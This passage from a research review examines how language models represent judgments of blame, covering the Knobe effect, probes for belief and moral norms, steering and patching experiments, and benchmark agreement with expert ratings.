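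Steering would need to be just as specific. If a researcher steers along a "caused it" direction at the tokens for the soldier, blame for the soldier should rise while blame for the general stays the same or falls. If blame rises for both, the direction is not tied to one person and may just make the model judge everyone more harshly.

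## Whether the harm was intended or foreseen

Suppose a neighbour's dog falls ill after someone sprays weedkiller along a fence. Ruth sprays because she wants the dog to fall ill. Sam sprays only to kill the weeds, knowing that the dog will fall ill. Tess doesn't know this will happen because she hasn't read the warning on the label. Uma has read her label, which says the product is safe for pets, but a factory mistake has made it poisonous. Ruth intended the outcome, Sam foresaw it, Tess negligently failed to foresee it, and Uma intended only the act of spraying.

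Most people would blame Ruth a great deal and Uma hardly at all, but the labels researchers use can blur these differences. Yu and colleagues define intention as deliberately performing the action, whatever its outcome, so all four people count as acting intentionally. Their foreknowledge label applies to anyone who foresaw the outcome or should have, which covers Ruth, Sam and Tess. These three therefore get the same labels, which don't train a probe to distinguish malice from carelessness. Yu and colleagues chose the narrow definition of intention so that they could vary the deliberate act and foreknowledge separately. This is reasonable, but when Shaver, and Malle and colleagues, write about intention, they often mean the intention to bring about the outcome.

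### The Knobe effect

Sam's case is the one where people use the word "intentional" in a surprising way. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story about a company chairman. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants the profit. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. Of the people who read this version, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. The others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% said he had helped the environment intentionally, even though he again foresaw the side effect and said he didn't care about it.

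Knobe found the same pattern with a military story that resembles the artillery exercise. A lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill sends a squad to the top, knowing that this will move the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire or, in the other version, out of it. In the first version, 77% of participants said he intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire, but in the second only 30% said he intentionally took them out of it. Across both stories, participants gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and 1.4 for praise. Those who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the side effect intentional (a correlation of 0.53).

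The effect extends beyond visitors to one park. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, gave the chairman story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. They found that 90.5% called the harm intentional and only 7.5% called the help intentional, a larger difference than in nearly all earlier studies.

### Bias, or part of the concept?

In law and traditional moral theory, whether someone acted intentionally helps determine how much they are to blame. On that view, the Knobe effect looks like a mistake, because people's disapproval of the chairman leads them to exaggerate his intention, much as Alicke's theory of blame would predict. *The Dual Process model*, a study of how mental load affects these judgments, treats "intentional" as an intuitive but illogical answer in the harm story, because the chairman was not trying to cause harm.

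Knobe's own explanation is that moral considerations are part of how people understand intentional action. In a later version of his account, people compare the agent's attitude with the attitude they think the agent ought to have. On a scale from −10 (strong reluctance) to 10 (strong desire), the chairman's indifference is 0. If people think he should be at −5 about harming the environment and at 5 about helping it, he is more willing to harm and less willing to help than they think he should be. If they call a side effect intentional whenever the agent's attitude reaches the expected level, they will call the harm intentional but not the help, without making an error. The asymmetry also persists with verbs such as "decide" and "oppose", as *Assessing the Knobe Effect in Autistic and Non Autistic* points out, so it is not specific to the word "intentionally".

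Readers may also attribute different attitudes to the two chairmen. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of theories of moral judgment, argues that because people normally try to prevent harm, indifference to a harm suggests some willingness to see it happen, while indifference to a benefit doesn't. When researchers made the harmful chairman less welcoming of the side effect and the helpful one more welcoming, people judged the two side effects equally intentional. And when participants could choose other descriptions, they rarely chose "intentionally". Instead, they said that the chairman had knowingly brought about the side effect, equally for harm and help. This is good evidence that a forced yes-or-no question exaggerates the effect of morality on judgments of intention.

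Ngo, Kelly and colleagues (2015) argue in *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* that bad and good side effects need separate explanations. In one experiment, participants rated a neutral side effect, which aroused little emotion, as more intentional than a good one, which aroused more, so the strength of emotion alone can't explain the ratings. In another, stronger negative emotions went with higher ratings of intention for bad side effects but not for good ones. Instead, participants rated good side effects as less intentional the rarer they thought the behaviour was.

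Their statistical model also fitted the data better when blame came between emotion and intention than when intention came between emotion and blame. But these analyses relate ratings from the same people and can't establish which judgment came first. And *Cold Side-Effect Effect* concludes that emotion does not mediate the influence of moral considerations on judgments of intention.

The disagreement affects whether removing the effect from a language model would improve it. If the effect is a bias, the model's judgments would be more accurate without it. If Knobe is right about the concept, the model would then misrepresent how people use the word "intentionally". If people are inferring something about the chairman's attitude, the model would be missing relevant evidence.

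### Models before and after finetuning

*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) found the effect in language models by giving the chairman story to four models, 100 times each. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro always called the harm intentional and never called the help intentional. Llama 2 showed a smaller difference. The uniform answers may partly reflect memorization, since Knobe's story and results are widely available online. Like the human participants, the models rated blame or praise before judging intention, so the first answer could have influenced the second.

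In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) ran a more informative test, using less famous stories and investigating where the effect comes from. They compared pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, with finetuned versions of the same models, which were trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. They used 80 scenarios from Ngo and colleagues, half with bad side effects and half with good ones. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill intentionally caused their deaths. The researchers sampled 283 answers per scenario from each model, matching the number of people in an earlier study, and varied the randomness of the sampling.

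The table shows the average rating for bad side effects minus the average for good ones.

| Model | Pretrained | Finetuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

For comparison, the gap was 3.15 among 22 people who rated 20 of the scenarios. Finetuning increased the gap in every model. Among the finetuned Gemma models, the gap grew with size, but the two Llama models had similar gaps despite an eightfold difference in size.

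Raimondi and colleagues conclude that finetuning is the main source of the effect. But the pretrained models could also have rated good and bad side effects similarly because they were not really doing the task. The pretrained versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-27B, for example, gave average ratings between 3.56 and 4.83 for both good and bad side effects. Picking numbers from 0 to 10 at random would average 5. After finetuning, Gemma-2-27B averaged 9.83 for bad side effects and 3.76 for good ones. Finetuning may have taught the model to judge bad side effects differently, or only to express as a number a distinction it could already make.

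Clear cases would help to tell these possibilities apart. If a pretrained model rates Ruth, who wants the dog to fall ill, much higher than Uma, who has no way of knowing about the poison, then it can do the task, and its small gap for foreseen side effects is some evidence about moral bias. The gap is uninformative if the model rates both women about 4. The 80 scenarios can't provide this check, because in all of them the agent foresees a side effect and doesn't care about it.

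The finetuned models' high ratings are also ambiguous. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral reasoning, gives models moral priorities to follow. Models followed them more readily when causing harm meant pulling a lever than when it meant a more direct act in a transplant case. The paper suggests that this may come from a trained tendency to avoid anything associated with harm. A similar tendency could make a finetuned model answer any question about killing babies with a high number. One could test this by adding scenarios in which Bill has no way of knowing that the gadget is dangerous. A model that judges his intention should then give a low rating, even if the outcome is terrible.

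### Patching the finetuned model

Raimondi and colleagues then tried to locate the effect inside the models. At every layer, they compared the average hidden state at the last token of the prompt between the bad and good scenarios. The difference was small in the pretrained models but large in the middle and later layers of the finetuned models, and the researchers infer that finetuning encoded the bias there. But the finetuned models also give higher numbers for bad side effects, so their hidden states must differ by the time they answer, and the comparison may only show where the models form their answers.

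The researchers tested this more directly with a patching experiment. They ran a scenario through both versions of a model, replaced the finetuned model's hidden states at one layer with the pretrained model's, and let the remaining finetuned layers produce the answer. They repeated this for each layer. At the most effective layer, the gap fell from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral-7B, and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B.

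Patching layer 15 removes the effect of finetuning on 15 layers, because a hidden state accumulates the output of earlier layers. The pretrained model does all the processing up to and including layer 15, and only the later layers are finetuned. The researchers therefore understate the intervention when they describe it as patching "just a critical layer". To show that layer 15 itself is critical, they would have to replace only what that layer adds to the hidden state.

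Very different behaviour can also produce a gap of zero. A patched model has no gap if it gives 7 to every foreseen side effect, good or bad, or if it answers 5 regardless of the story. The average ratings for bad and good side effects would distinguish these cases, but Raimondi and colleagues report only the difference between the averages after patching.

Patching reduced the gap to 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B, below the pretrained values of 0.24 and 0.51. This suggests that patching did more than restore the pretrained models' judgments. Joining layers from two versions of a model may have made its ratings less sensitive to the story. The low values may also be partly due to chance, because they are the smallest gaps found at any layer.

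The researchers tested the patched models on four standard benchmarks to check for general damage. They report that performance stayed largely comparable to that of the finetuned models, with average losses of around 1 percentage point. The changes were larger on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

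| Model | Benchmark | Pretrained | Finetuned | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 63.4 | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 45.1 | 54.1 | 53.4 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 59.5 | 53.4 | 59.3 |
| Mistral-7B | TruthfulQA | 42.6 | 55.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MMLU | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | TruthfulQA | 45.4 | 60.2 | 55.4 |

On MMLU, all three patched models were within 1 percentage point of their pretrained versions. Mistral-7B also lost about three quarters of what finetuning had added on TruthfulQA, although Llama-3.1-8B kept nearly all of its improvement. The patched models weren't broken, since they still answered most MMLU questions correctly. But the patch undid a good deal of finetuning unrelated to intention, and it may also have undone the ability to give a sensible rating. Patching shows that the gap depends on changes finetuning made before the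 patched layer, but not that those changes amount to a separate moral bias.

### What the agent believed

To distinguish Sam's case from Uma's, a model has to track what each believed about the weedkiller. Researchers have studied this ability with false-belief stories of the kind five-year-olds can solve, in which someone moves an object while another person is away.

A 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, trained linear probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The probes could separately decode what the main character believed and what the reader knew to be true. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) likewise decoded the main character's belief from many attention heads in models that process images or video as well as text. In Zhu and colleagues' study, however, the patterns for the character's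 belief changed with details of the prompt that shouldn't matter, while those for the reader's knowledge were fairly stable. This could be one reason Yu and colleagues found foreknowledge harder to decode than intention, although their foreknowledge label also includes what an agent should have foreseen.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a model solves these stories. The researchers worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 attention heads. In one example, a food truck moves while Alice is either watching or looking away. They copied the output of one head at a time from one story into another and measured how the model's answer shifted. Heads in layers 29 to 35 mattered most when the stories differed in whether Alice's belief was out of date, and heads in layers 36 to 46 mattered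 most when they differed in the correct location. When the stories differed in both, the sum of the two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.98 with the combined effect.

Many of the heads that mattered for outdated beliefs also mattered for other outdated information. Sahin and colleagues replaced Alice's belief with a photograph taken before the move, and then with a copied variable in a computer program that keeps its old value after the original changes. They then steered 22 of the heads in the belief stories, using directions from each task. The directions from the photograph task shifted the model's raw output scores towards the wrong answer by 23.2 points, compared with 20.9 for those from the belief task and 15.6 for those from the code task. Shuffling the directions among the heads almost eliminated the effect. Transfer from the belief task to the code task was weaker, with the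 belief directions having only 36% of the effect of the code directions.

The model therefore seems to use a fairly general signal that something no longer matches the world. This signal can't determine blame by itself, because Grace's belief is false in both the fatal accident and the failed poisoning. To assign blame, the model also has to identify what she thought was in the container.

Sahin and colleagues found a step that could do this. When they changed the mismatch signal just before the heads that retrieve the answer, those heads shifted their attention between the object's old and current locations. The signal thus directs the heads to the right part of the story. A model could use the same process to find the word "sugar" on the label of Grace's container, but the experiments tested only questions about what someone believed or what something showed, not questions about blame.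 The paper also leaves open whether the model has other mechanisms specific to beliefs.

Judging negligence also requires judging what a person could have learned and ought to have checked. Tess and Uma differ in this, but both are wrong about the weedkiller and neither expects the dog to fall ill. A perfect probe for their beliefs would give the same result for both, even though Yu and colleagues' foreknowledge label would differ between them.

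### What an "intention" probe might detect

People's use of "intentional" depends on the outcome, so a researcher who labels stories by asking readers whether the agent acted intentionally may train a probe that detects something other than intention. The table shows the ideal output of four probes for six kinds of story. The third probe follows the majority's answers to Knobe's question, and the fourth detects whether the agent deserves blame.

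| Outcome | Agent's attitude | Desire | Foresight | "Intentional" | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Wanted it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | Foresaw it, didn't care | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | Couldn't have foreseen it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | Wanted it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Good | Foresaw it, didn't care | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | Couldn't have foreseen it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all the stories end badly, the last three probes give identical results. A researcher could then report that a model represents intention when the probe actually detects foresight or blameworthiness. Adding stories with good outcomes distinguishes all four probes.

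All of Yu and colleagues' stories have bad outcomes. Their intention label records whether the act was deliberate, so it doesn't match any column of the table. A direction trained on such stories may still partly represent disapproval, since agents who cause harm by a deliberate act often deserve more blame.

Good outcomes would also make the steering test more informative, because in stories about harm, a direction representing either intention or moral disapproval would raise blame. In the story of the chairman who helps the environment, steering a model along its supposed intention direction should increase the praise it assigns him if the direction represents wanting the outcome, since he would seem to have meant to help, and decrease it if the direction represents disapproval. Running the same test on pretrained and finetuned versions of a model could show whether finetuning mixes disapproval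 into the intention direction, provided the pretrained version can tell clear cases such as Ruth's and Uma's apart.

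## Whether the act broke a norm or a duty

In the path model, blame begins when an observer notices that an event has violated a norm. If the harm was unintentional, blame also depends on whether the agent had a duty to prevent it. Several different things in a language model's hidden states could pass for a representation of such a norm. Suppose a child gets into trouble in a swimming pool while the lifeguard on duty reads a magazine. A "norm" probe might detect any of the following:

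- The story is about a moral matter.
- Someone's conduct deserves disapproval.
- A particular kind of norm is at stake, here the norm of protecting people from harm.
- The lifeguard, unlike the guests, had a duty to watch the pool.

In a story about a moral matter, having a duty and deserving disapproval can easily occur separately. If the lifeguard jumps in and saves the child, the story is still about a moral matter and the lifeguard still had a duty, but there is nothing to disapprove of. If a guest steals the lifeguard's wallet, the guest deserves disapproval but never had a duty to watch the pool.

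Only the kind of norm and the agent's duty are close to the appraisal described in theories of blame. A probe for moral subject matter would respond to the lifeguard's story no matter who was at fault. Disapproval is almost the same as the verdict, so finding it in the hidden states reveals little about how the model reached that verdict.

### Moral subject matter

Much of the research on norms in language models uses moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgments draw on several partly distinct concerns. These are usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a linear probe for each of the six concerns, mainly on the small open model OLMo-2 1B, to distinguish sentences about that concern from neutral sentences matched for length, grammar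 and topic. Each probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer. But with only 16 test sentences per concern, a probe with a true accuracy of about 79% could also get a perfect score.

The angles between the probes are more informative. If the model only registered that a sentence was about morality, the six probes would have nearly the same weights, and the cosine between any two would be close to 1. If the concerns had nothing in common, it would be close to 0. The average was 0.26 in a middle layer. To see what this means, suppose each probe's weights combine a shared direction s with a direction uᵢ of its own:

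wᵢ = √c · s + √(1 − c) · uᵢ

If s and all the uᵢ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the cosine between any two probes is c. With c = 0.26, the shared direction accounts for 26% of each probe's squared length and the other 74% is specific to that probe's concern, so the six probes overlap but are mostly distinct.

The shared part might have come from the method, since each probe contrasts loaded text with neutral text. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson built six probes for non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment, in the same way. Their average cosine was only 0.013, but it rose to 0.53, higher than for the moral probes, when the non-moral concepts were all contrasted with a single set of neutral sentences. A study that uses one neutral set for every concept could therefore find a shared "moral" direction unrelated to morality. Even with matched sentences, the shared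 part may reflect emotional charge, because moral sentences tend to be emotional. A set of emotional but non-moral sentences, which Reblitz-Richardson names as the missing control, would help to settle this.

The directions also depend a good deal on the sentences used to find them. In the larger OLMo-2 7B, Reblitz-Richardson computed directions for the same concerns from 30 published vignettes and compared them with the original ones. The cosine was 0.19 between the two care directions and 0.07 between the two authority directions. These values are above chance in such a large space, but below the average cosine of 0.41 between different concerns within the original set, measured in a similar way. The comparison is a little unfair because five vignettes per concern give a noisy estimate, but the two authority directions still differ too much to speak of a single one.

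Stories about blame often involve a conflict between norms. The soldier in the artillery exercise has to choose between protecting the workers and obeying an order, which sets care against authority. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on 15 kinds of dilemma, including one in which a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The two concerns in a dilemma explained about 12% of its direction, compared with 4% for unrelated concerns. The paper suggests that much of the rest represents the conflict itself. However, the dilemmas were short narratives while the other sentences were plain statements, and the paper attributes the separation between the two groups of directions to this difference in style.

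A probe that has found a useful direction can also misclassify texts written in a new style. On the dilemmas, the probes for authority and loyalty classified texts at near chance, yet in more than 95% of pairs the moral text still lay further along the direction than its neutral counterpart. The direction was still useful, but the cut-off between "yes" and "no" was wrong for the new texts. Someone who trains a probe on single sentences and applies it to stories should therefore check whether it ranks the stories correctly before concluding that it has failed.

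None of this requires the model to distinguish breaking a norm from keeping it. A probe trained to tell moral sentences from neutral ones can succeed just by detecting that a sentence is about harm or loyalty.

### Approval and disapproval

The probes that Xu and colleagues trained on ETHICS are closer to detecting approval or disapproval, because each predicts the right answer to a two-way moral question. They transfer unevenly between the parts of ETHICS, which is some evidence against a single scale from good to bad, although differences in wording could also cause this. Their confidence also stayed high when transfer failed, so high confidence doesn't show that a probe trained on one kind of moral question is reliable on another. In the worst transfers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy exceeded 0.4. A probe with 95% average confidence and 51% accuracy, for example, has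 a gap of 0.44.

The deontology part of ETHICS, which contains requests and excuses, comes unusually close to testing judgments about an agent's duty. In one item, someone who is supposed to bathe the dog refuses because the dog is going to the groomer that day. The answer depends on whether this reason releases this person from this task, much as the soldier example depends on whether the soldier's orders excuse firing. In Llama-3.3-70B, the deontology probe was most accurate at about layer 30 of 80. However, paraphrasing changed these probes' predictions too much for this result to be good evidence that the model represents duty.

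### Which kind of norm?

Comparing one violation with another isolates the kind of norm better. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the artillery story, did this in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared about 200 short vignettes for each of five moral foundations with vignettes in the same style about breaches of mere convention. In a typical vignette for the care foundation, a girl laughs at a student who has forgotten her lines in a school play. The direction for care is the average hidden state at the end of the care vignettes minus the average for the conventional ones.

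Both sets describe violations, so comparing them should remove some of what all misconduct has in common. It may not remove differences in the degree of disapproval, since people presumably condemn cruelty more than bad manners. The moral vignettes did not score uniformly more negative on a word-based sentiment measure, but such a measure mostly reflects tone, and neutral words can describe a very wrong act.

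Yu, Yi and colleagues then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the seven models without instruction training, posts about a foundation lay 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations further along its direction than comparison posts did. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen post with the label scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison post. Guessing would give 0.5, and the median was 0.61 for authority, the clearest foundation, and 0.56 for loyalty, the weakest. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the layer with the best separation for each result. The directions carry over from tidy vignettes to ordinary writing, but they would often misclassify a single post.

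These directions existed before instruction training, which then changed them. Raimondi and colleagues, by contrast, found the Knobe effect mainly in finetuned models. A model may learn distinctions between kinds of norm from text alone and only later learn to use them when rating someone's conduct.

The Reddit posts hardly separated loyalty from authority in any of the 14 models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two were 0.07 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.82 for sanctity and authority. In 12 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although moral foundations theory groups it with care. If a soldier refuses an order that would endanger comrades, authority and loyalty conflict, and a probe built from these directions would probably have trouble identifying which norm the soldier had broken.

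Yu, Yi and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out what the directions consist of. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. The hope is that each feature has one recognizable meaning. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the set held about 131,000 features, of which 64 were active at each token. The researchers selected the ten features closest to each foundation's direction, had GPT-5.1 describe the web texts that activated them most, and asked experts in the theory to check the descriptions.

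Many of these features seem to mark a topic. One "care" feature responds to graphic suffering, including a passage in which maggots eat rabbits alive and nobody has done anything wrong. One "authority" feature responds to descriptions of company hierarchies, and a "fairness" feature responds to discussions of the strength of evidence in medical studies. A feature for hierarchies would probably be active throughout the artillery story because the story involves a general, a platoon leader and a soldier, whether or not any of them disobeyed an order or abused their rank.

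Steering did affect the models' answers when Yu, Yi and colleagues pushed hidden states along each direction while the model filled in a questionnaire about its moral values. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the matching score rose roughly in proportion to the strength of the push at the chosen layer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because small pushes along almost any direction change a model's output roughly in proportion, and with dozens of layers to choose from, the change will probably be upwards in at least one. Pushing along the ten selected features had a larger effect than pushing along the overall direction in 17 of 20 comparisons, so even features that mark topics can shift the answers.

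A direction that made the model agree more strongly with every statement would also raise these scores. In a second experiment, the researchers pushed the models from authority towards care and gave them a different questionnaire, scored so that general agreement would cancel out. This push should raise concern for others and lower attachment to tradition and conformity. The scores moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases, although some scores were averages of others, so the cases are not all separate tests. Answers to a single question about political views moved as predicted in only 4 of the 14 models.

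These results are reasonable evidence that the directions affect which values a model endorses. But endorsing care as a value is different from judging that a lifeguard failed to provide it, and the questionnaires don't describe anyone who could be blamed.

### Separating the norm from the verdict

Any direction connected with norms may also encode the answer the model is about to give. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) addresses this with a two-by-two design. Half the questions mention a rule, as in "Given the social rule that…", and ask whether an action is acceptable. The other half ask this in light of the action's outcomes and effects. The correct answer is "acceptable" for half of each group and "unacceptable" for the rest. The training set has 180 questions of each of the four kinds.

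This balance serves the same purpose as crossing belief with outcome in a vignette. A probe that detected only the correct answer would identify the framing correctly just half the time, so a probe that does much better must be detecting something else.

In three models, Shi trained one probe for the framing of the question (rule or consequence) and another for the correct answer. The table shows how strongly the hidden states' positions along the two probes' directions correlated with the labels and with each other.

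| Model | Framing direction with framing | Framing direction with answer | Answer direction with answer | Two directions with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.899 | 0.025 | 0.856 | 0.030 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.888 | −0.032 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.978 | 0.007 | 0.909 | −0.021 |

The two are almost completely separate, so the framing probes are not simply detecting the correct answer. But the design balances the questions by the correct answer, not by the model's answer, which is often different. Qwen2.5-7B answered only 61% of the test questions correctly, while the answer probe classified all of them correctly. The answer probe must therefore be detecting something other than the model's answer, perhaps features of the scenarios that correlate with the label. Of the 60 consequence questions whose correct answer was "acceptable", the model got only 11 right. If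 it tends to answer "unacceptable" whenever a question mentions consequences, its answers still vary with the framing, and the framing probe could be detecting those answers. Balancing the questions by the model's answers as well would rule this out.

Steering Qwen2.5-7B along the framing direction had a large effect on its verdicts. On rule questions, Shi found that a positive push raised the log odds of "acceptable" over "unacceptable" by 2.03 when the correct answer was "acceptable" and by 2.88 when it was "unacceptable". A rise of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7. In a comparison at a lower strength, random pushes had a little under half the effect of the framing direction. The positive push thus made the model more permissive whether or not permission was right. It may have changed how the model weighs rules, or it may only have made the word "acceptable" more likely.

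A positive push along the answer direction raised the same measure by 1.11 for rule questions with the answer "acceptable" but lowered it by 0.41 for the corresponding consequence questions. This supports Shi's claim that the two directions have different effects, although the result is odd for a direction that supposedly represents permission. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, because a second table, for what appears to be the same layer and strength, lists a fall of 1.08 where the main table has the rise of 2.03.

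Shi's best argument against a general bias towards "acceptable" comes from ten pairs of questions in which the two framings have opposite correct answers. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a drug and must choose between a child and a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list. Giving it to the older patient is acceptable under a first-come-first-served rule but unacceptable if the aim is to save the most years of life. Steering raised accuracy on the rule versions from four out of ten to seven and changed none of the answers to the consequence versions. But a general bias could have the same effect, because it would correct a wrong "unacceptable" in the rule version of the doctor's case and would not change the answer to the consequence version if the model was already confident in it. Shi acknowledges that confidence may explain why the consequence answers did not change.

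The framing probe may also detect little beyond phrasing. It classified 19 of 32 newly written questions correctly, three more than expected from guessing, while a simple keyword search classified 24 correctly. When Shi held out the deontology questions from ETHICS, in which both framings begin with "Given that", the probe scored 52%. Removing the two directions from the hidden states changed the model's judgments very little, so the model does not depend on them alone.

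Even a perfect framing probe would detect only how a question is asked, not whether anyone in the story has broken the rule. The two-by-two design is more valuable than this result because it can be applied to an agent's duty.

### Whose duty?

Whether an act breaks a norm often depends on who is involved. Steve can tell his friend Nancy a secret without breaking a norm, but Nancy breaks one if she passes it on to Bob. Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, studied such cases in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They wrote 500 pairs of scenarios in which the same information about the same person is shared appropriately in one and inappropriately in the other. A probe trained on these pairs also worked fairly well on a separate privacy benchmark, with an AUC of up to 0.84.

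The researchers could also separately decode the type of information, the recipient and the conditions under which the information was shared. This is weaker evidence about norms, because whether a norm has been broken depends on the combination of these factors. A probe that identifies which of five recipients a scenario mentions detects only one of them, and the same recipient may be acceptable for news about the weather but not for other information.

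The models also did not reliably follow norms that a probe could decode from them. In role-play scenarios where it could reveal a secret, Llama-3.1-8B leaked private information 42.5% of the time. The probe used prompts that asked the model to judge whether sharing was appropriate, whereas the role-play asked it only to respond in character, so the model may not have made the same judgment in both. Steering along all three directions together reduced the leak rate to 5%, but steering along one at a time increased it. Wang and colleagues had expected the dimensions to provide separate controls, but being able to decode a dimension separately does not guarantee that steering along it alone will have a sensible effect.

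None of these studies of moral foundations, ethical frameworks, framing or privacy shows that a model represents which agent broke a norm and uses that representation in assigning blame. They label sentences, questions or exchanges of information rather than individual agents. Yu and colleagues do label each agent's duty to prevent the harm, and they could decode it with close to 90% accuracy in three of their five models.

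To separate such a duty from the verdict, a researcher could cross the two as Shi crossed framing with the correct answer. The pool would supply stories like these:

| | Little blame | Much blame |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty to watch the pool** | The lifeguard faints just before the child goes under. | The lifeguard sees the child and goes on reading. |
| **No such duty** | A guest who is facing the other way notices nothing. | A guest trips the lifeguard to stop the rescue. |

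If there were equal numbers of each kind of story, a probe that detected only blame would be right about duty half the time. The stories would also need to include a parent who has agreed to watch the pool and a lifeguard who has the day off. Otherwise, the probe could succeed by detecting the word "lifeguard". A researcher would then have to check how much blame the model assigns to each person. If it blames the lifeguard who fainted, the stories no longer separate duty from the blame the model assigns.

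## Testing judgments of blame directly

Yu and colleagues, whose paper supplied the artillery story, were the first to look for appraisals inside language models while the models judge responsibility and blame. The paper came out in October 2026, and nobody appears to have published a reply or a replication yet. They collected expert judgments on thousands of questions and compared them with the judgments of 32 language models. They then probed and steered five small open models along five dimensions: intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, controllability and obligation.

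The results were strongest for intention and obligation. Probes decoded both well in the larger models, and steering along either dimension moved verdicts in the predicted direction in all five models. The intention result is more convincing, because a probe could score well on obligation just by detecting an agent's role. For both dimensions, it is unclear whether steering changes an appraisal or only makes the verdict harsher.

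### The stories and the experts

Yu and colleagues produced 472 controlled stories by varying the facts in eleven templates based on scenarios from psychology. Each story is in Chinese and English and has two or three agents to judge. In five templates, no one is responsible for anyone else's conduct, as when a car hits a cyclist during a driving test. Three templates pair someone who makes a mistake with a supervisor, such as a parent or a graduate student's advisor. The other three involve orders, as in the artillery exercise.

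Another 864 stories come from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. One language model rewrote the posts as short third-person stories with invented names, and a second screened the results. Each of these stories has a single agent to judge.

Two experts in social psychology, who did not know the hypotheses, independently rated each agent's responsibility and blame as no, low, medium or high. They chose the same label for 86.8% of the 8,800 questions. Yu and colleagues discarded the rest, which left 7,639. The models therefore answer only the clearer questions.

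The experts judged blame under instructions to consider the agent's intention, knowledge, freedom of action and duties, along with any excuses. The study then looks for nearly the same dimensions in the models, so the expert ratings are not independent evidence that people assign blame this way. The steering tests avoid this problem because they compare a model's verdicts with and without steering and don't use the experts' ratings.

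### How well models agree with people

Yu and colleagues measured agreement by counting exact matches and by rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose the experts rate the general's blame as low, the platoon leader's as high and the soldier's as medium, while a model answers medium, high and high. Only one of the three answers matches exactly. The rank correlation for this story is 0.87, because the model puts the general lowest and its only ordering error is to tie the soldier with the platoon leader.

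Grok-4.3 did best on both measures, with 58% exact agreement and a rank correlation of 0.627 across responsibility and blame. The table shows the results for blame alone. Its middle five rows show the models that Yu and colleagues later probed.

| Model | Exact agreement on blame | Rank correlation on blame |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 60% | 0.702 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42% | 0.460 |
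| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 0.308 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 25% | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16% | 0.009 |
| Always the most common label | 31% | 0 |

Guessing at random among the four labels would be right 25% of the time, so the two smallest models show almost no ability to assign blame as the experts do. Agreement with the experts rose steadily with size among the study's 23 open models. The hidden states of these five models may therefore be a poor guide to those of a model that judges blame well.

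Even Grok-4.3 did poorly on stories about supervision and orders, in which duty and coercion matter most. Its rank correlation for responsibility was 0.665 in stories where nobody answered for anyone else, 0.320 in those about chains of command and 0.231 in those about supervisors. Telling models to analyse the five dimensions before answering did not help much. Averaged over all models, exact agreement was 40.5% for direct answers, 41.9% when models analysed the dimensions first and 43.1% when they were simply asked to think step by step.

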